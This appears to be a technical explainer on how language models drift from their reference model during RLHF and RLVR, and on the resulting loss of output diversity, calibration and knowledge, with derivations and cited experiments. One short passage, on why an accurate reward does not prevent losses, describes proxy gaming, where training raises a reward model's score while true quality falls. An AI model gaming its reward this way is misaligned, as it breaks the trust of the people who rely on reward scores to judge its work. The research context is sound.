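# What language models lose as they drift from their reference model: diversity, calibration and knowledge

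## What is the reference model, and how is drift from it measured?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Developers train the model in stages, and each stage after the first shifts this distribution. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually saved at the start of a stage, and researchers measure drift by comparing the current model with it. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

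### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2026) gives a base model the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

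Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on prompts paired with good answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. In preference training, which comes next, people compare responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs.

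The choice of reference model has varied from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied preference training to OpenAI's GPT-2. Its reference was the pretrained model for summarisation and a copy first fine-tuned on books for tasks about writing style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used the SFT model, and this became the usual choice for preference training. In RLVR, the reference is typically the model that training started from, which may be a base model or one that has already been through preference training.

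Modern training recipes chain several stages, so a figure for drift means little unless we know which model it is measured from. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised training, a long RLVR run, a second supervised stage on about 800,000 samples and then more reinforcement learning. The KL from the start of that last stage can be small even if the final model is far from the base model. For some 2026 systems, which earlier model counts as the reference is partly a matter of choice. Kimi K3, as Lambert describes, merges nine separately trained specialists into one model.

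### The objective and its solution

The standard objective for this kind of training, with x for the prompt and y for the response, is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy || reference)

The policy is the model in training. E[r] is the average reward of its own samples, and the KL coefficient β sets how much reward a given amount of drift must earn to be worthwhile. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

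π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a set of slides that accompanies the book, gives the short proof. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy π and this π\* gives

KL(π || π\*) = KL(π || π_ref) − E[r] / β + log Z(x)

Multiplying by −β and rearranging turns the original objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

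The solution multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one response has a reward one point higher than another, training multiplies its odds over the other by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore concentrates probability on the highest-reward responses, while a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. Two responses with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference, and a response with zero probability there stays at zero.

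The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Values of β from different projects are therefore comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale.

Some current recipes drop the penalty by setting β to zero. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models that do this. Lambert also reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final version omitted it. Drift from the starting model can still be measured in such runs, though nothing in the objective keeps the policy near that model.

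### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Reverse KL, which the objective above uses, averages log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's samples. Forward KL averages log(reference probability / policy probability) over the reference model's samples. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time.

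| Policy's probabilities for A and B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

A nat is the unit of KL when it is calculated with natural logarithms. As the policy's probability of giving B approaches zero, reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats, while forward KL grows without limit. The usual penalty, reverse KL, is therefore small and capped when the policy abandons a good answer. It is much larger when the policy favours an answer the reference rarely gave. If the reference gave A only 0.01% of the time and the policy gave it 99.99% of the time, reverse KL would be 9.2 nats. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising forward KL from the training data to the model.

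### Which tokens, and which prompts

Published KL figures may refer to one token or to a whole response. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that the KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token position. The same total therefore means less drift per token in a longer response. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 nats of drift on one of their style tasks, where responses were 24 tokens long, or 0.25 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token chain of reasoning, 6 nats would be 0.006 nats per token.

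The distinction also affects training, because an early token can steer the response towards text where policy and reference differ sharply. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the gradient of a whole-response penalty weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios at that position and all later ones, while a per-token penalty uses only the local log-ratio. The per-token penalty therefore ignores a token's effect on later divergence, which the written objective includes.

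KL also depends on the prompt, so researchers report an average over some set of prompts. The penalty in training covers only the training prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, ended with an RLVR stage on roughly 10,000 prompts. A KL measured on those prompts would show how far the model's answers to similar problems had moved, but it wouldn't directly measure the change in its answers to a request to translate a letter. Answers to prompts outside training can also move, by more or by less, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

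### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the KL between two large language models exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response. The standard method is to sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. This average is right in expectation, but single samples can be far off. For the 99%/1% policy in the table, the true KL is 0.64, but 99 samples in 100 give 0.68 and the other gives −3.91, even though a KL can never be negative.

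A popular alternative adds (reference probability / policy probability − 1) to each sample's log-ratio. The added term averages to zero, so the expected value is unchanged, and no estimate can fall below zero. In the same example, though, 99 samples in 100 give 0.19 and the rare one gives 45. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) also found high variance in practice in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The plain estimator gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 at one sample per prompt. The alternative gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. It did worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the policy occasionally produced text to which the reference assigned a much higher probability. Their own method still samples the response but computes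 the exact KL over the full vocabulary at each position, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

A good estimate of KL can still make a bad penalty. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the plain estimator directly in the loss gives a gradient that is zero on average, so it adds noise to training without penalizing drift. For a single choice among responses, using the popular alternative in the same way gives the gradient of *forward* KL. Over a sequence of tokens, it applies forward KL token by token along text the policy has written, which does not match any standard divergence over whole responses.

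The way the penalty is coded can matter as much as the value of β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared implementations using RLVR on mathematics problems, with the initial model as reference. The reward came from checking the final answer, so errors in a learned reward model could not explain the results. Subtracting the plain estimator from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, trained stably, but putting it in the loss caused instability at several values of β. The alternative estimator trained stably in the loss, but in the reward it led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested. Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct gradient gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model higher scores at β = 0.05, by about 6% in relative terms on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training task.

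### β, KL, steps and reward

Discussions of "how hard" a model was optimised often slide between quantities that can move separately.

β is a setting, and the KL actually reached is an outcome. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at "quite different values" of KL, which made them hard to compare. Their remedy for some experiments was a controller that chose a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy had drifted too far and lowering it when the policy was too close. Amini and colleagues saw the same spread when they repeated one training set-up five times with the plain estimator: both KL and reward varied considerably. The formula for π\* does fix one KL for each β, but only for a policy that has fully converged, and real runs usually stop earlier. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues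 knew the true reward function, their policy was still well short of the optimum after two million sampled continuations.

The number of training steps is also a poor stand-in for drift. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the second half of a run added about three times as much as the first. But Lambert shows an RLVR run at β = 0 in which KL rises and then fluctuates while reward keeps increasing. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, causes drift without any training. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16.

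A nat of KL also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and pointed out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting reward. They concluded that KL is useful for measuring drift within one method but poorly suited to comparing methods.

### Why an accurate reward does not prevent losses

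The best-known danger of drift is proxy gaming, in which training raises the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this using a large reward model in place of human judges. As the policy drifted, its score from this model first rose and then fell.

Output diversity, calibration and existing knowledge can suffer even when the reward is exactly right. Diversity can suffer because the reward scores one response at a time, so a policy that always gives the same correct proof gets the same reward as one that alternates among ten. The KL penalty favours keeping all ten, but, as the table showed, the penalty for keeping only one is capped.

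Calibration can also fail when the checker that rewards correct answers makes no mistakes. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, where answer A is right for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. If the model gives A and B in those proportions, it is well calibrated and gets 58% of the questions right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always answers A, it gets 70% right. The checker's rewards therefore push the model towards always answering A, which raises its accuracy to 70% but its computed confidence to nearly 100%.

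A model can lose knowledge and skills in training because the reward covers only the training prompts. An update that improves answers to those prompts also changes weights that other tasks use, and the objective does not measure any damage to those tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored lower than the original GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation, and called this an "alignment tax". Their reward was a learned model that made errors, so the result does not isolate the cause. But even without those errors, the objective would not have covered translation except where the training prompts asked for it.

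## Must diversity fall when a model moves away from its reference?

Diversity usually falls in preference training and RLVR, but a model can move away from its reference without losing diversity. KL divergence is positive whether the model concentrates its probability on fewer responses or spreads it over more. Diversity falls because training on reward shifts probability towards a limited set of high-scoring responses, often ones that the reference already favoured.

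Entropy, the average of −log probability over a distribution's own samples, is the simplest measure of diversity to work with. It is zero for a model that always gives the same response, and log n for one that gives n responses equally often. It is only a rough guide to the diversity a reader would notice, because ten wordings of one proof count as much as ten different proofs, but it is useful because it has an exact relation to KL.

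### Entropy and cross-entropy

Writing H for entropy and splitting the logarithm in the definition of reverse KL gives

KL(π || π_ref) = −E[log π_ref] − H(π)

where the average is over the policy's samples. The term −E[log π_ref] is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy's responses are improbable under the reference. KL is therefore cross-entropy minus entropy, and one value of KL is compatible with many values of entropy. At the reference itself, cross-entropy and entropy are equal. Entropy rises above that starting value if cross-entropy rises by more than the KL, which happens when the policy gives enough responses that the reference rarely gave.

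Suppose the reference gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only A and B are correct.

| Policy | Accuracy | KL (nats) | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 0 | 1.280 | 1.280 |
| A and B only, in the reference's proportions | 100% | 0.357 | 1.040 | 0.683 |
| A and B only, half each | 100% | 0.367 | 1.060 | 0.693 |
| A only | 100% | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0 |
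| All four equally | 50% | 0.122 | 1.508 | 1.386 |

Moving to the uniform distribution raises entropy but lowers accuracy, so a reward for correct answers would not produce that drift. Removing the wrong answers nearly halves entropy. Any fully accurate policy must lose most of that amount, because the entropy of a distribution over two correct answers is at most log 2, or 0.693.

Three of the policies are always right, and the one that keeps the reference's proportions has the lowest KL. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, prove more generally that the solution of the standard objective has the lowest KL of all policies that reach the same average reward. Other policies with that reward can have more entropy. The difference in entropy is tiny in the table, but it grows when the reference gives one right answer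 much more often than the other. If the reference had given A 69% of the time and B 1%, keeping the proportions would leave an entropy of 0.075. An even split would have an entropy of 0.693, but its KL would be 1.44 nats higher.

### When entropy rises along the path

The solution of the standard objective can be written with λ = 1/β as a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(λr). At λ = 0 it is the reference, and it moves away as λ grows. Along this path, the average of any fixed quantity f changes at the rate Cov(f, r), the covariance of f with reward under the current policy. The log of the normalising constant, log Z, changes at the rate E[r]. Since KL = λ·E[r] − log Z,

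dKL/dλ = E[r] + λ·Var(r) − E[r] = λ·Var(r)

The cross-entropy changes at the rate −Cov(r, log π_ref). Subtracting the change in KL gives

dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log π_ref) − λ·Var(r)

The variance term always pushes entropy down, but the covariance term pushes it up if reward tends to be higher on responses that are unlikely under the reference. Entropy rises when this upward push outweighs the downward one, which happens exactly when reward and log-probability under the *current* policy have a negative covariance.

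If A and B are the correct answers, entropy falls all the way along the path. If C and D are correct instead, the reference is right only 30% of the time, and entropy first rises from 1.280 to 1.353 as accuracy reaches 49%. It then falls, returning to its starting value at about 68% accuracy and reaching 0.637 when the policy makes no mistakes. Training can therefore increase diversity before reducing it on tasks where the reference is usually wrong.

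Other derivations reach the same condition for training updates. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), one step of natural policy gradient, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, changes entropy by roughly −η · Cov(log π, advantage), where η is the step size and the advantage is the reward minus a baseline. The paper applies this to schemes that reward a model for its own confidence. The reward in these schemes is the response's log-probability per token, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls with each update. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the general identity that, for any smooth change in the policy, the rate of change of entropy equals minus the covariance between log-probability and its rate of change.

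The formula is much less useful for predicting a real run step by step. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance terms with measured changes in entropy during training and found generally weak correlations. The paper suggests this is probably because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while practical training uses a different optimiser. The derivatives above are exact along the path of ideal solutions, but a real model may not stay on that path.

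### The first small step, and the worst case

Close to the reference, KL is about λ²·Var(r)/2 and the gain in reward is about λ·Var(r). Eliminating λ gives

reward gain ≈ √(2 · Var(r) · KL)

entropy change ≈ −ρ · s · √(2 · KL)

where s is the standard deviation of log π_ref and ρ is its correlation with reward, both under the reference. Reward and entropy therefore both change with the square root of KL at first. If ρ is zero, the square-root term for entropy disappears, leaving a smaller change of the order of KL itself.

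A square root is steepest at zero, so the earliest drift has the largest effect per nat. With A and B correct, the first 0.01 nats along the path raise accuracy from 70% to 76% and lower entropy by 0.06. At 0.04 nats, accuracy is 82% and entropy is down by 0.14, so quadrupling the KL roughly doubles both changes. The first 0.01 nats are only 3% of the KL needed to reach the fully accurate policy, but they produce a tenth of the total fall in entropy and a fifth of the gain in accuracy.

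Pinsker's inequality limits how much the average of any property can differ between policy and reference, if the property can be scored from 0 to 1 on a single response, such as being correct or being a refusal. The difference cannot exceed √(KL/2) when both averages are over the prompts on which KL was measured. This is a worst-case limit that holds however training moved the policy. For the move to A and B in proportion, the limit is 0.42 and the actual change in accuracy is 0.30.

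*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) used this kind of bound to explain why researchers such as Gao and colleagues repeatedly found that measured reward grew with √KL. Reward models have no fixed range, so Mroueh extended the bound to rewards whose extremes under the reference are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance σ². The gain in reward is then at most √(2σ²·KL), whatever the training algorithm. Only a reward with heavier tails under the reference allows a larger gain.

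Mroueh also proved that the usual formula for the KL of best-of-n sampling is in general an upper bound. The true KL can be far lower when samples tie for the highest reward. In the four-answer example with a right-or-wrong reward, the KL never exceeds 0.357 nats if we pick at random among the correct samples, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

Pinsker's bound is informative only for small drifts. At 0.02 nats it limits any change to 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats the limit is 100 points, the largest change possible. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 nats per response on one task, well beyond that. The bound also doesn't apply directly to entropy, since −log π is unbounded and changes with the policy. It does apply to diversity measured on pairs, such as the chance that two independent samples use different methods. The KL for a pair is twice the KL for one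 sample, so this chance can change by at most √KL, where KL is the value for one sample.

### Why the optimum is often so narrow

The square-root approximation describes the start of the path, and common values of β lead far beyond it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when people disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward, so a perfectly trained reward model gives y a lead of log(p/(1 − p)). Putting that lead into the optimal policy gives

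π(y)/π(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With an 80/20 split, the odds are 4 to 1. If the reference gave the two responses equally often, a policy with β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, and gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent, 1/β, is usually between 10 and 100. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimal policy, so the same result holds.

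The reward in this example represents the 80/20 split exactly, but the objective still turns a clear majority into near-unanimity. The effect is similar with more options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives all four equal probability, the most popular policy would get 99.996% of the probability.

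Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to choices nobody cares much about, such as which of two synonyms to use, and expect the trained model to pick one nearly always. Whether it does depends on β. A 51/49 preference becomes 98/2 at β = 0.01 but only 60/40 at β = 0.1, and an exact tie leaves the reference's ratio unchanged. They also acknowledge that amplification isn't always harmful, because if the minority votes are mostly mistakes, it removes noise as a majority vote would.

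GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analysed the same optimum for rewards in general. If the reference gave two responses equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Responses with equal rewards keep the reference's ratio at any β, so lowering β in RLVR does not make a correct answer that the reference rarely gave more likely relative to one it gave often.

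When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the policy favors. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 possible outputs, including two groups of good ones. One group had a reward of 0.75, and the other, which was rarer under the reference, had a reward of 1.0. From the reward gap and the reference's log-probabilities (−4.05 and −5.95), they predicted that the two groups would be equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. A policy can give both groups substantial probability only in a limited range of β around this crossover.

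Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself for the loss of diversity. By the identity above, −β·KL equals β·H(π) + β·E[log π_ref], so β sets the strength of both an entropy bonus and a pull towards text that is likely under the reference. Lowering β to weaken the pull also weakens the bonus. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own coefficient. This is a fair criticism of the penalty's design, but the penalty doesn't create the pressure to collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes that pressure to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula for the optimum supports this reading: at β = 1, an 80/20 preference and an even reference give an 80/20 policy, and a larger β moves the policy closer to 50/50.

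The opposite claim, that the penalty prevents collapse, is also too strong. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same identity and proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference did. It concludes that the optimum cannot collapse, but that probability could be as low as one in a million, and a user would then be very unlikely ever to see the answer.

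### Is "mode-seeking" the explanation?

Many accounts of lost diversity attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence. Lambert calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it penalizes a model so little for giving a good answer almost no probability that the model can concentrate on one peak, or mode, of the target distribution and miss the others. Forward KL, by contrast, is "mode-covering".

Two divergences are easy to confuse here. The penalty measures how far the policy is from the *reference*, while the full objective, which includes the reward, minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the *optimum* π\*. The mode-seeking argument is about the second divergence. In the 80/20 example, π\* itself puts 99.9999% of its probability on one response. A policy that matched it perfectly would be just as narrow, so mode-seeking isn't needed to explain the result.

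Mode-seeking can matter when π\* has several peaks, but only if the model cannot represent them all. GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. With reverse KL, the curve settled on one peak, while with forward KL it stretched across both. When they gave every outcome its own adjustable probability, both directions recovered the whole target. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) places the same condition on mode-seeking. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that the two directions also nearly agree once the policy is close to the target, but warns that a small β can put the target far from the policy before training starts.

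Switching the penalty to forward KL does not turn training into a mode-covering fit. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Correct answers with equal rewards still keep the reference's ratio. Unequal rewards still produce a lopsided policy, though a much less extreme one. For the 80/20 preference with an even reference, this formula leaves the minority's choice with 3.5% at β = 0.1 and 0.4% at β = 0.01. That is far more than the 0.0001% under reverse KL at β = 0.1, so the direction matters more here than GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on β and reward gaps might suggest. It is also well short of 20%.

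The best case for the mode-seeking account comes from RLVR. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) point out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum for a very small β is the reference with its wrong answers removed. This target keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, so they conclude that the loss of diversity must come from how training approximates it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover towards this target, using a range of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Those close to reverse KL gave results like ordinary reinforcement learning, with more theorems proved at the first attempt but fewer proved at least once in 256 attempts. A divergence closer to forward KL achieved the widest coverage of any method they compared.

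The target was the same throughout, so its shape can't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show that the model was unable to represent the target. Kruszewski and colleagues say that the divergence could change either the best fit a limited model can reach or the route that training takes, and they leave the test that would distinguish these to future work. Most of their reinforcement learning baselines also had β = 0, where the objective no longer favours the filtered reference over a single correct proof. Their run with β = 0.1 largely kept its coverage.

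### Collapse beyond the optimum

Some training runs produce models that are less diverse than the optimum of their objective. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally, provided the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model gave more often. The optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A collapse to 1 could therefore match the optimum only if the starting model almost never gave 2, and a collapse to 2 could not match it because the starting model favored 1.

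Chance in sampling can reduce diversity even when all valid answers earn the same reward. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer that learned to find paths through a network of 100 nodes, with a reward of 1 for any valid path and no KL penalty. Once every sampled path is valid, the updates average to zero, but each one still raises the probability of the path just sampled. They proved that the policy's expected distance from an even spread over valid steps never shrinks under these updates. In their experiment, diversity kept falling after accuracy had reached 100%, until the model gave only one path for each pair of start and end points. Accuracy on new pairs then got worse as training continued.

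The proof assumes that the raw reward drives the updates. Many current methods instead subtract the average reward of a group of samples, which makes the update zero when every sample in the group is right. Chance can still favour one correct answer earlier in training, when some samples are wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty preserved many paths but lowered training accuracy. Under their analysis, training with the penalty can still converge to a policy that has dropped a valid step completely. The penalty acts through the policy's own samples, so a step that the policy never samples produces no gradient to bring it back.

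## How much output diversity does post-training remove, and at which stage?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that two versions of the open model Olmo 3 kept only 34% and 38% of their base model's output diversity after all post-training stages. Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Earlier experiments had found large losses during reinforcement learning, but they started from the supervised model and so did not measure what supervised training had already removed. The size of the loss also depends on the measure, because a model can vary its wording a lot while repeating the same content.

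### Measures of diversity

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. If a set of responses contains T n-grams in total and U different ones, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the expectation-adjusted distinct n-gram score (EAD) is

EAD = U / (V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in T random draws from V possible items. This corrects for length, since longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance. Researchers usually average the score over n from 1 to 5.

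Embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate network turns each response into a vector, and responses with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of responses. It is close to 0 when every response has the same content.

The Vendi score uses the same cosines to estimate the effective number of distinct responses in a set. The cosines for K responses form a K-by-K matrix. Dividing this matrix by K makes its eigenvalues sum to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. For sixteen responses, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all unrelated.

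These measures can disagree even when they are computed from the same cosine similarities. If 16 responses consist of two unrelated ideas, each repeated eight times, the average embedding distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If every pair of responses is instead 0.53 apart, the average distance is the same but the Vendi score is 7.7.

Measures of diversity in wording and in meaning often disagree. On story-writing prompts, one Olmo 3 version had an EAD of 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but an embedding distance of only 0.20, compared with the base model's 0.54. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses varied vocabulary to express nearly identical content. Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each response, since such repetition lowers the score and base models often repeat themselves at low sampling temperatures. At the higher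 temperature recommended for the base model, its EAD was 0.36.

All these scores can measure diversity among several responses to one prompt or among single responses to many prompts. A model that always gives the same summary of a given article has no diversity within a prompt, but its summaries of different articles may still vary as much as another model's. A model that starts every answer with the same apology loses diversity across prompts.

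### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the first controlled comparison of the stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning with β = 0.05 and the supervised model as reference. For each of 500 test posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1. Among summaries of the same post, both EAD and embedding distance were much lower after reinforcement learning. A third measure, which uses a classifier to count contradictions between responses, did not differ meaningfully.

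They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, EAD within a prompt fell from 0.79 after supervised training to 0.07 after reinforcement learning. Sixteen copies of a single summary would score about 1/16, or 0.06, so the model was writing almost the same summary each time it was given the same post. Embedding distance within a prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.06. *Across* prompts, both scores were the same before and after reinforcement learning, 0.87 for EAD and 0.73 for embedding distance, so summaries of different posts still varied as much as before.

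LLaMA lost a little diversity across prompts. Kirk and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous evidence that preference training can pull answers to different inputs towards a common style. The reward model's scoring alone doesn't explain the loss, because best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model left diversity across prompts about as high as in the supervised model, or higher.

They found no meaningful differences on general instructions, and suspected that measures designed for short texts work poorly on long answers. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did find a loss of diversity on general instructions. They compared four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using ten responses per prompt. Embedding distance fell by 23% to 47% on Reddit summaries and by 25% to 37% on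 general instructions. In one of the instruction-following models, the share of distinct n-grams rose while embedding distance fell, so measuring only distinct n-grams would have shown a gain in diversity.

### Does a stronger KL penalty preserve diversity?

Kirk and colleagues tested β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that larger values lowered diversity, and generally lowered the quality of the summaries too. This was unexpected because a larger β should keep the policy closer to the supervised model, which was the more diverse one in these experiments.

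In two other experiments, a stronger KL penalty preserved more diversity, as expected. Sun and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with β = 0.05 and β = 0.075, and the larger value gave more diverse responses and a lower reward. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) replaced reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. Its method samples a batch of completions, trains on the one the reward model scores highest, and repeats. With no KL penalty, the model reached the highest reward, but its completions became very similar. With a coefficient of 0.35, reward was slightly lower and similarity stayed almost the same as in the base model. In a sweep from 0 to 0.5, repeated with five random seeds, a range of coefficients gave both high reward and varied completions. This range was wider when training started from an instruction-tuned model.

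The SuperHF result conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' less than it seems to, because the two experiments used different penalties and different measures of diversity. The SuperHF penalty is a forward KL, which heavily penalises dropped responses. The SuperHF measure was word overlap between pairs of completions from the same test dataset, apparently answers to different prompts. It was suited to detecting the stock phrases that Mukobi and colleagues had noticed, such as apologies and invented claims to be on a technology company's support team. It would probably not detect a model that gives one fixed but distinctive answer to each question.

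The conflict with Sun and colleagues is harder to dismiss, since they used the usual reverse penalty and measured diversity among responses to the same prompt. But they compared only two values of β, which differed by a factor of 1.5, while Kirk and colleagues' values spanned a factor of 100. Diversity could rise with β over a narrow range and still fall over a wider one. The reward models also differed, so a β of 0.05 may not have the same effect in both projects.

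The ideal solution of the objective gives no obvious reason for diversity to fall as β grows towards 1, so the cause probably lies in how the runs trained. The penalty is estimated from single samples, and a larger β amplifies the noise in those estimates. This could explain the lower quality at large β, but the policy may also simply have given up reward to stay closer to the reference. Kirk and colleagues plot win rates and diversity for the sweep but not the KL that each run reached, so readers cannot check whether a larger β kept the policy closer. Their result is a good reason not to assume that raising β will restore diversity in a real run, but it is weak evidence that staying near the reference reduces diversity.

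### The stages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training, which let Karouzos and colleagues include checkpoints from before supervised fine-tuning. They compared 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, story writing and questions about contested values. For most tasks, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts.

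The Think checkpoints write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct checkpoints answer directly, and their supervised stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both sets then went through DPO and a form of RLVR with no KL penalty. Six further checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning before scoring, so the figures cover only the final answers.

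The table shows the change at each stage in average embedding distance within a prompt, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their output diversity on average. In Think, therefore, supervised training caused nearly all the loss, without using a reward or a reverse KL penalty. It fits the model to its data, so if two related teachers wrote all the data, a model that fits it well will produce a narrow range of outputs.

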